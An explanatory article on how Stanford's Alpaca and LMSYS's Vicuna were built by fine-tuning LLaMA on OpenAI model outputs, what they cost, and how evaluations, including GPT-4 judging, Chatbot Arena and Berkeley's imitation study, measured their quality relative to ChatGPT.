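# Alpaca and Vicuna: what it cost to imitate ChatGPT with LLaMA, and what the imitation achieved

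## How Alpaca and Vicuna were built and what they cost

Alpaca and Vicuna are chatbots that university researchers released in March 2023. Both teams started with LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and trained it to answer using text that OpenAI's models had written. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, puts the cost of the Stanford model at under $600. *Vicuna* (2023), by LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from Berkeley and four other institutions, puts the cost of its model at about $300. Both teams reported quality close to that of OpenAI's models.

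Developers train a chatbot in two rounds. In pre-training, a neural network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's base model GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 with the help of human ratings. OpenAI later built on that work to make ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. Nobody outside OpenAI could download either model, but developers could pay to send prompts to text-davinci-003 through an API, a connection between programs.

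Outsiders lacked a good base model until 24 February 2023, when Meta AI announced LLaMA in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). It was free to approved researchers and came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, hence "7B"). *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13B version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. A research group could now attempt imitation, which means fine-tuning one model, the student, on the outputs of another organisation's model, the teacher, without seeing the teacher's weights, training data or probabilities.

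### Alpaca: 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003

Fine-tuning requires thousands of instructions with good answers, which take people a long time to write. Stanford adapted Self-Instruct, a method that uses a language model to write them instead.

Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, each with one instruction and one worked example. In every round, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and prompted GPT-3 to continue the list. It then prompted GPT-3 to identify which new tasks were classification tasks and to write inputs and answers for each task. The program discarded any instruction whose wording overlapped too heavily with one already in the pool, along with tasks that mentioned images or graphs, and added the rest to the pool. The process produced about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked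 examples and cost around $600 in API charges.

The examples were noisy. One of the paper's authors checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples. When Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the improved set, the model did 10% better in human ratings. This experiment trained GPT-3 to imitate text-davinci-003, as Stanford would train LLaMA to do three months later.

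Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seed tasks and used text-davinci-003 to write everything else, including the instructions. The project's code repository, Stanford Alpaca, lists the other changes. The team wrote a new prompt that specified what a good instruction should look like. They requested 20 instructions at a time, which spread the cost of the long prompt over many examples. They also stopped handling classification tasks separately and generated one worked example per instruction instead of Self-Instruct's two or three. This produced 52,000 unique instructions with answers. About 40% included an extra input, such as an article to summarise.

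The fine-tuning was ordinary supervised learning. The program placed each instruction in a fixed template, had LLaMA 7B predict the answer token by token, and adjusted the model's weights to make text-davinci-003's wording more probable. It went through the data three times in batches of 128 examples, or about 1,200 weight updates. The run took three hours on eight A100s, the Nvidia data-centre processors then standard for such work. One A100 would not have been enough, because full fine-tuning of a 7B model takes roughly 112 gigabytes of memory and an A100 has at most 80.

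Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, and the same limit applied to Alpaca. OpenAI's terms of use also prohibited using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

### Vicuna: 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT

LMSYS collected its training data from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations for others to read. The team gathered about 70,000 conversations, in which real users asked questions for their own purposes. Many of these conversations had several exchanges, while every Alpaca example ends after one answer.

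LMSYS cleaned the raw pages by converting the HTML back into plain formatted text and filtering out some inappropriate or low-quality samples. It also split long conversations into segments short enough for the model to process at once. LMSYS used Stanford's training code with two substantial changes.

The first change was to compute the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, only on the chatbot's turns. The model read the user's messages as context but was not trained to reproduce them. The second was to raise the maximum context length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048, long enough for several exchanges. Longer sequences need far more memory, so LMSYS used gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, and flash attention, which computes the links between tokens in small blocks without storing the full table.

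*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, describes an enlarged ShareGPT collection of 125,000 conversations, split into 257,000 sequences. It holds 370 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million in Alpaca's data. Its answers average 373 tokens, while Alpaca's average 65, or a few sentences.

### Rebuilding the two bills

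Data was the larger of Alpaca's two costs. Its 52,000 examples cost under $500, or less than one cent each. OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens for text-davinci-003 at the time, so $500 would have bought 25 million tokens, nearly six times the size of the finished dataset. If the actual cost was close to $500, most of it went on prompts, which OpenAI also charged for, and on instructions that the filter rejected.

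Stanford's figure of "under $100" for training was accurate for some cloud providers, though only barely. The training took three hours on eight A100 processors. A summer 2023 guide from SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs on cheap cloud machines, lists a machine with eight A100s at $32.77 an hour on Microsoft's cloud and $40.22 on Google's. At those prices, three hours would have cost $98 on Microsoft's cloud and $121 on Google's.

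Training was the only item in Vicuna's cost. LMSYS trained the 13B model on eight A100s for one day, or 192 GPU-hours, and reported that it had cut the cost from around $1,000 to $300, or about $1.56 per GPU-hour. It saved money by paying less for the same amount of computing. Cloud companies sell idle capacity at a steep discount as "spot" machines, which they can take back at any moment. SkyPilot's software detected these interruptions, found the next cheapest machine in any region, and restarted the job from the last saved copy of the model. At Google's prices in the SkyPilot guide, 24 hours cost $965 at the normal rate and $309 at the spot rate, which closely match the reported figures. The cost of the 7B version fell from $500 to about $140 in the same way, which implies some 90 GPU-hours at $1.56 each.

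Using discounted spot machines can delay a job. An interrupted job loses any work done since the last saved copy and may then have to wait for a free machine. Wu (2024), in *Sky Computing with Intercloud Brokers*, recalls that Vicuna's tight release date made this a real concern, and that it further motivated research already under way on finishing spot jobs by a deadline.

| | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 13B |
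|---|---|---|
| Training data | 52,000 instructions with answers | about 70,000 conversations |
| Cost of data | under $500 | nothing |
| Fine-tuning | 24 GPU-hours | 192 GPU-hours |
| Price per GPU-hour | at most $4.17 | about $1.56 |
| Cost of fine-tuning | under $100 | about $300 |
| Earlier pre-training of the LLaMA model | 82,432 GPU-hours | 135,168 GPU-hours |

Vicuna looks cheaper than Alpaca only because its data was free. Its training run used eight times as many GPU-hours.

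At OpenAI's API prices, LMSYS would have paid an estimated $400 to $800 for the 70,000 conversations of the first version. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* priced gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens in March 2023, a tenth of the rate for the company's older GPT-3.5 models. At that price, the 370 million tokens of the later dataset would cost $740. The actual charge would be higher because a program that holds a conversation through the API must resend the earlier messages with every new one, and OpenAI charges for them again. With 2.9 exchanges per sequence, that roughly doubles the total, to about $1,450. Scaling these two totals down to 70,000 conversations gives the range for the first version.

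Some of the ShareGPT answers came from GPT-4, which was much more expensive. Microsoft charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of answer from April 2023. If GPT-4 had written the entire larger dataset, it would have cost close to $30,000, which is the upper limit. The first Vicuna probably cost around $1,000 for data and training together. Neither estimate includes the value of the users' half of the conversations, which tens of thousands of people wrote for free.

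### What the bills leave out

Pre-training is by far the largest measurable omission. Touvron and colleagues report 82,432 GPU-hours for LLaMA 7B and 135,168 for the 13B model, on the same type of processor that the two university teams used. At Vicuna's spot rate of $1.56 per GPU-hour, pre-training the 13B model would cost about $211,000, some 700 times the cost of Vicuna's fine-tuning run. Pre-training the 7B model took more than 3,400 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning Alpaca. The spot rate understates the cost of pre-training, because spot machines can be withdrawn and are a bad fit for a job that needs hundreds of processors working in step for weeks. At Google's normal price, the 13B run would have cost about $680,000.

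That figure covers only the final, successful run. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the LLaMA family took 2,048 A100s about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs account for 777. By the paper's formula, the full 2,638 megawatt-hours correspond to about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost more than $9 million at Vicuna's rate.

LMSYS's announcement discloses the training costs of both Vicuna and LLaMA in a table. The table lists Vicuna's as "$300" and LLaMA's as "135K GPU-hours", so readers have to convert the units themselves to compare them.

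The teacher's cost is harder to estimate. GPT-3, the ancestor of both OpenAI models, has 175 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues list 809,472 GPU-hours for OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, which would cost about $1.3 million at Vicuna's rate for one pre-training run. OpenAI then paid people to write model answers and to rank its models' outputs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the computing for that stage at about 0.2% of what pre-training had taken. Vicuna's fine-tuning run took 0.14% of LLaMA 13B's. A low computing cost for the last step is therefore not unique to imitation. At this stage the imitators saved mostly human labour, because the teacher's answers already reflected the labellers' work and cost a cent apiece, or nothing.

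The bills also leave out the teams' own labour. The Stanford Daily reported that five PhD students and three faculty members built Alpaca in less than two months. LMSYS credits nine students and three advisors for Vicuna. Zheng and colleagues later paid their evaluators, mostly graduate students, around $35 an hour to compare chatbot answers, a wage at which $600 buys about 17 hours of work.

The remaining items are smaller. Neither team gave a cost for trial runs, though there may not have been many, because Vicuna reused Alpaca's code and, according to Stanford's repository, nobody had tested whether the batch size was the best. Stanford's evaluation took the time of its five student authors, and LMSYS's took about 320 requests to GPT-4. Hosting adds up faster, since a public demo that keeps one A100 busy uses 24 GPU-hours a day, as much as Alpaca's entire training run. Stanford closed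 its demo within a week of the launch, and Taori and colleagues gave hosting costs and weak content filters as reasons.

The $600 for Alpaca and the $300 for Vicuna are marginal costs, covering only what it takes to build one more chatbot after someone else has paid for the base model and the teacher model. They are correct as marginal costs, and calculations from public price lists match them to within a few per cent. They don't show what it would cost to build ChatGPT from scratch. The same caution applies to the reported costs of the cheap reasoning models of 2025, which their developers calculated in the same way. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford faculty on the project, did not expect Alpaca to change the competition between companies. He told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA and that "the base language model is still a key bottleneck".

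## How their quality was compared with ChatGPT's

At launch, both teams judged quality by comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. Stanford had people compare Alpaca with text-davinci-003. LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, compare Vicuna with ChatGPT. Both models were further behind in later tests, most of them by the same two groups.

### Alpaca: 90 wins to 89

Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had produced each one. They used the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which covers everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89.

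With 179 decided comparisons, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 179), or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's win rate is about 43% to 58%, so the result is consistent with Alpaca being slightly better than text-davinci-003 or losing to it 57% of the time. The evaluation set had 252 prompts, and Taori and colleagues do not say whether the other 73 were ties or were never rated.

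The Self-Instruct test prompts were also easy. LMSYS objected in its Vicuna announcement that the best chatbots could answer them well, which made differences hard for people to see. The test may also have favored Alpaca, because Wang and colleagues wrote both the test prompts and the seed tasks behind Alpaca's training data, though they wrote the seed tasks without reference to the test.

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be too small and narrow. They also warned that Alpaca made things up, seemingly more than text-davinci-003 did. In one of their examples, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

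In May 2023 all eight Alpaca authors and one new colleague published a larger test, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). Paid crowd workers again compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, this time on 805 prompts that included the original 252, and picked the better one. Alpaca 7B, which the paper labels "SFT 52k" after its 52,000 training examples, won 40.7% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Untuned LLaMA 7B won only 6.5%, so fine-tuning on text from OpenAI's model closed most of the gap on this measure.

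The group then released *AlpacaEval*, an automatic version with GPT-4 as the judge. Its leaderboard on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives Alpaca 7B a win rate of 26.5% against text-davinci-003. The 805 prompts are the same as before, but text-davinci-003's answers are longer this time, which probably explains much of the drop. The switch from human to automated judging probably explains less, since AlpacaFarm's own panel of automated judges had given Alpaca 39.2%, close to the human figure.

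None of these tests compared Alpaca with ChatGPT, but press reports did. New Atlas' *The genie escapes* carried the headline "Stanford copies the ChatGPT AI for less than $600" and described text-davinci-003 as ChatGPT's underlying language model. The Stanford Daily also put "a new ChatGPT" in its headline, although the article correctly named GPT-3.5. Substituting ChatGPT for text-davinci-003 made Alpaca look better, since ChatGPT beat text-davinci-003 on 86.1% of AlpacaEval prompts.

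### Vicuna: 92% of ChatGPT's score

LMSYS had GPT-4 write the questions and mark the answers. The team chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding, mathematics and rough numerical estimation, and selected ten questions in each. For each question, it sent GPT-4 a single prompt containing Vicuna's answer and another model's. GPT-4 scored both from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and LMSYS added up each model's 80 scores.

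| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna-13B's total | Lower total as share of higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (untuned) | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the announcement's title is based on total scores given by GPT-4. Vicuna received 638 points and ChatGPT 693, a ratio of 92%. Their averages per question were 8.0 and 8.7. In the note marked by the asterisk, the evaluation is described as "fun and non-scientific", with a call for more rigorous work.

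Vicuna could still be much worse than ChatGPT despite earning 92% of its total score, because the ratio of their scores doesn't measure their relative ability. Untuned LLaMA-13B earned 74% of Vicuna's total even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90% of the questions.

Vicuna's total also changed with the opponent, from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 evidently scored each answer partly by comparison with the other answer in the pair, so the scores did not measure quality on a fixed scale.

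In the same verdicts, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions and rated ChatGPT's higher on the other 55%.

### Errors in GPT-4's marking

An LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, can change its verdict when the answers swap places. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured this position bias on LMSYS's 80 questions, using LMSYS's prompt, which instructed the judge not to let the order affect its judgment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to ChatGPT's on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The two orders produced conflicting verdicts on 37 of the 80 questions. At launch, LMSYS had used only one prompt per question, so its 45% figure came from judging each pair of answers in only one order.

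Vicuna's lead over Alpaca was much more stable, with a win rate of 92.5% whichever answer came first. Swapping the order changed the verdict mostly when GPT-4's scores were within a point of each other, and had little effect when they were three or more apart. GPT-4's scores were therefore enough to establish that Vicuna's answers were preferable to Alpaca's, but not how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT.

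Wang, Li and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4 as a judge. They had it explain its reasoning before giving scores, sampled several judgments, and averaged the results over both orders of the answers. GPT-4's agreement with the majority view of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 62.5%. The individual annotators agreed with that majority 71.7% of the time on average.

Judges also tend to favour long answers. To test this, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one by restating every item in other words. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only two. But GPT-4 still favoured longer answers in ordinary comparisons. With a prompt from LMSYS, it chose the longer answer 74% of the time, compared with 64% for people, according to AlpacaEval's PyPI page. This preference probably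 helped Vicuna against Alpaca, since the answers in Vicuna's training data were several times longer than those in Alpaca's.

Answer length can reverse a ranking. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Human raters compared its answers with text-davinci-003's and preferred ChatGPT's 52.9% of the time. A 7B model that the team had trained further on human ratings won 55.1% of the same kind of comparison. Dubois and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's lower win rate to the limit. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT had no such limit, it scored 86.1% and the 7B model scored 41.2%.

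In mathematics, GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten problems with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, and it marked an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In one problem, a customer bought books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 could calculate the total of $280 by itself, but when one of the answers it was marking gave $295, it accepted that figure and repeated the faulty sum. The failures fell to three in 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then shown its own solution while marking. LMSYS had acknowledged the weakness at launch, but still counted the mathematics scores towards the 92%.

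### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

In June 2023, after announcing Vicuna, Zheng and colleagues on the Vicuna team published a more careful evaluation. They wrote 80 new questions by hand, each with a follow-up, and named the set MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored each model's answers separately, so a model's score no longer depended on which other model it was compared with.

Vicuna-13B, by then retrained on the larger ShareGPT collection, averaged 6.39 out of 10, and ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5, averaged 7.94. Vicuna's score was therefore 80% of ChatGPT's, down from 92% when LMSYS made the same calculation in March. Alpaca-13B scored 4.53. Untuned LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, which is 41% of Vicuna's score, down from 74% in the March test. The ratios fell because the harder questions widened the gaps between the models' scores.

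Vicuna's scores also dropped more than GPT-3.5's when a conversation continued past the first question. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, Vicuna's average fell from 6.81 on the opening questions to 5.96 on the follow-ups, while GPT-3.5's fell from 8.08 to 7.81.

Zheng and colleagues also broke the results down by subject. The table below gives each model's average win rate against the other models in the test.

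| Category | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM knowledge | 47.0% | 52.8% | 5.8 |
| Humanities | 47.5% | 53.8% | 6.3 |
| Writing | 39.7% | 50.9% | 11.2 |
| Reasoning | 20.1% | 32.6% | 12.5 |
| Coding | 36.9% | 55.0% | 18.1 |
| Extracting information | 29.2% | 48.8% | 19.6 |
| Roleplay | 39.2% | 60.6% | 21.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 63.8% | 45.8 |

Vicuna came closest to ChatGPT when explaining a topic in prose and fell furthest behind in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. The gap was not always smaller on prose tasks, though, since it was wider in roleplay than in coding.

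The narrow gaps are also weaker evidence than the wide one. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent for 86% of mathematics questions but only 44% of STEM questions and 36% of humanities questions. A judge that cannot reliably tell two answers apart will tend to make the models look alike.

On Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS opened in April 2023, a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The visitor learns which models they were only after voting. LMSYS converts the votes into ratings using the Elo system, best known from chess. If two models are *d* points apart, the lower-rated one should win 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their contests, with a tie counting as half a win.

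LMSYS's table for 24 April to 19 June 2023, based on 42,000 votes, rates GPT-3.5 at 1130, Vicuna-13B at 1061, Alpaca-13B at 930 and LLaMA-13B at 826. These ratings imply that Vicuna would win about 40% of its contests against GPT-3.5, Alpaca about 24% and untuned LLaMA about 15%. The ratings had not fully settled. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)*, which covers votes up to 22 May, gives ratings that imply 37% for Vicuna.

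These votes probably understate the differences on difficult work. LMSYS cautioned that visitors ask few hard questions and often cannot tell which answer to them is better. It also found that visitors penalise a refusal to answer more than a subtle error. Vicuna's expected win rate against Alpaca, based on the Arena ratings, is 68%, compared with 92.5% when GPT-4 judged their answers to LMSYS's questions.

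### How well GPT-4 matched human preferences

Despite its faults, GPT-4 predicted people's preferences about as well as another person could. Zheng and colleagues collected around 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When participants disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Participants found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

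This supports ranking Vicuna between Alpaca and ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence for exactly how far apart they are, because agreement with people fell to about 70% for the most closely matched models and approached 100% only for very unequal ones. Preferences also don't measure accuracy, and the AlpacaEval page warns that crowd workers often favour style over facts.

Newer judges have some of the same problems. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to only about 0.48 after correction for chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Length had almost no effect on these judges, but position bias ranged from negligible to severe. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever answer came second. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that formatting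 now matters more than position. Four of its five judges chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, in a sample where two human readers chose it 57% of the time.

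## The Berkeley test of what imitation copies

In spring 2023 the high ratings for Vicuna and similar models persuaded many people in the technology industry that closed laboratories would soon have no advantage. The best-known statement of this belief is a leaked Google memo titled "We have no moat", where "moat" means an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote the memo and circulated it inside the company in early April, according to Fortune (2023). The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), but said it disagreed with the memo.

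Sernau argued that outside developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He called the best small models "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". His examples included Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, although he considered its evaluation "suspect", and Koala, a $100 chatbot from Berkeley. People preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time.

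Later in May, Koala's seven authors and one new colleague published a much less optimistic study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether imitation had copied ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

### Broad and narrow training data

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and OpenAI's older, 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on ChatGPT's output. They varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and compared two kinds of data.

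The broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, covered whatever people asked ChatGPT. It combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests had little wording in common. When the team sorted 50 ShareGPT requests by type, about a third asked for a piece of writing and only 16% were general questions.

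The narrow dataset, NQ-synthetic, targeted only the skill tested by Natural Questions, which is giving short factual answers to questions that people typed into a search engine. The team took ten question-and-answer pairs from that test, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and asked for similar pairs with answers of a few words. This produced 6,000 pairs.

The team then evaluated the models in two ways. For the first, 71 crowd workers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three people rated each pair, and the majority view counted. The ratings cost about $5,000, more than eight times what Alpaca cost in total. The team left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers.

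The second was a set of tests with known right answers. Besides Natural Questions, the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and HumanEval, which checks whether short programs written by the model work.

### High ratings, flat test scores

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave slightly lower ratings but showed the same trends. Sernau's claim looked sound on this evidence alone.

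The test scores did not support it. Training on the broad data did not raise accuracy on any of the benchmarks, even with more of it. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | 10% | 15% |
| Narrow (NQ-synthetic) | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the narrow data closed 36% of the gap between the 7B model and ChatGPT (5 of 14 points) and 64% of the gap for the 13B model (7 of 11 points). Training on the broad data widened both gaps by about half.

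Most of the gain in the narrow result probably came from LLaMA learning to give short answers with facts it already had, rather than learning new ones, because 6,000 pairs can hold the answers to only a small part of what people ask a search engine.

Answer format may also explain part of the drop with broad data. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, which ChatGPT's conversational style makes less likely. Gudibande and colleagues blame the drops on a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The paper is inconsistent about whether the prompts included three worked examples, which would have shown the models what form of answer to give. The 13B model's fall from 20% to 15% is therefore good evidence that it did not gain much knowledge, but weak evidence that it lost any.

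Using a better base model improved the results, while adding more imitation data did not. Ratings and benchmark scores both rose steadily from the 1.5B model to the 13B one. Size doesn't explain all of that rise, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained on different text. But the two LLaMA models are closely related, and after the same broad training the larger one scored 15% and the smaller one 10%.

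### What the models did copy

To find out why the raters were so impressed, the team measured how closely the 13B model's answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. It also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set that ChatGPT gave to the same prompts. The resemblance between those two sets is a rough ceiling for the 13B model, because ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt vary.

| Measure of style | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
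|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Imitation closed 97% of the gap in the use of lists and all of the gap in tone. Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens, and the gap in tone had closed completely by then.

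One answer in the paper shows how this could mislead a rater. The question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's behaviour according to the rewards it collects. Actor-critic methods add a component, the critic, that estimates the expected reward and so makes the adjustments less erratic. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct.

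The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. It states that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate, but only a reader who already knew the subject would notice.

The models also copied ChatGPT's caution. The team gave them sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily a model produces offensive text. The imitation models' output was much less toxic than the base model's, and its toxicity fell further with more training data, as the models learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

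Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models. They thought a company with a much stronger base model had little to fear from imitators, and that a company was more exposed if its only advantage was private fine-tuning data for somebody else's base model. The peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added a test of school mathematics with the same result but softened the wording. Its abstract no longer calls imitation "a false promise" and says it is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

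### Does training on unfamiliar facts teach guessing?

The team's explanation was that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it to draw on that knowledge. LLaMA was pre-trained on a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as in the largest imitation dataset.

On this account, imitation may teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it has the facts. ChatGPT's answers contain many facts that LLaMA never learned, and training rewards the imitation model for stating them anyway. Gudibande and colleagues took this idea from earlier writers, including John Schulman of OpenAI, and did not test it.

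In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues put factual questions to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, many times with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, and sorted the rest by how reliably the model got them right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on the same number of question-answer pairs but with a different share of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

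The copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at its best point in training, but only 25.8% once it had memorised its training data. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. The accuracy of a copy trained on facts that the base model sometimes got right fell only from 43.6% to 43.2%. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", and the decline in accuracy disappeared.

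Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, but in this experiment accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data and fell only as the model went on to memorise the unknown facts. Gudibande and colleagues made a single pass, so the experiment supports their general warning but doesn't explain the drop they found on Natural Questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on newer models and questioned the cause. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. All the facts were equally unknown, so if the model were learning to guess, both kinds should have done equal harm. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic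 and by at most 4 when they were codes. The researchers concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples, the closest of the later tests to the original imitation models. An LLM judge's preference for its answers rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. Its accuracy on facts it had not trained on fell from 82.0% before fine-tuning to 79.5% at the end, well below the best run's peak of 86.9%. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the judge's preference still rose to 47.2% and factual accuracy finished at 86.0%. A model can evidently learn most of an assistant's manner while losing little factual accuracy.

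However, fine-tuning on claims unknown to the base model can still encourage guessing. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took human-written answers to ordinary requests and removed selected claims, so that the remaining factual claims were all known to the base model, half known, or all unknown. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on known claims declined 214 times, and evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. The model trained on unknown claims declined only four times, and evidence supported 39.1% of its claims. Both training sets contained the same number of refusals, so the difference came from the factual content.

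The two 2026 results are compatible because the studies measured different failures. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts that a model could previously recall, while Becker and colleagues measured how readily a model writes about people it has little information on. The model trained on known claims was more cautious, but it also made about 1,000 fewer correct statements in total because it declined so often.

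### Vicuna's gains on MMLU

Later results gave less support to the claim that broad imitation adds nothing on benchmarks. About two weeks after the Berkeley study, Zheng and colleagues reported MMLU scores for several versions of Vicuna, and the scores rose with the amount of ShareGPT data. The table also gives each model's score on MT-Bench, their GPT-4-graded test of chat quality.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
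|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.8M tokens, 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B | 184M tokens, first exchanges only | 44.1% | 6.04 |
| Vicuna 7B | 370M tokens, full dataset | 47.1% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 47.0% | 2.61 |
| Vicuna 13B | 370M tokens, full dataset | 52.1% | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0% | 7.94 |

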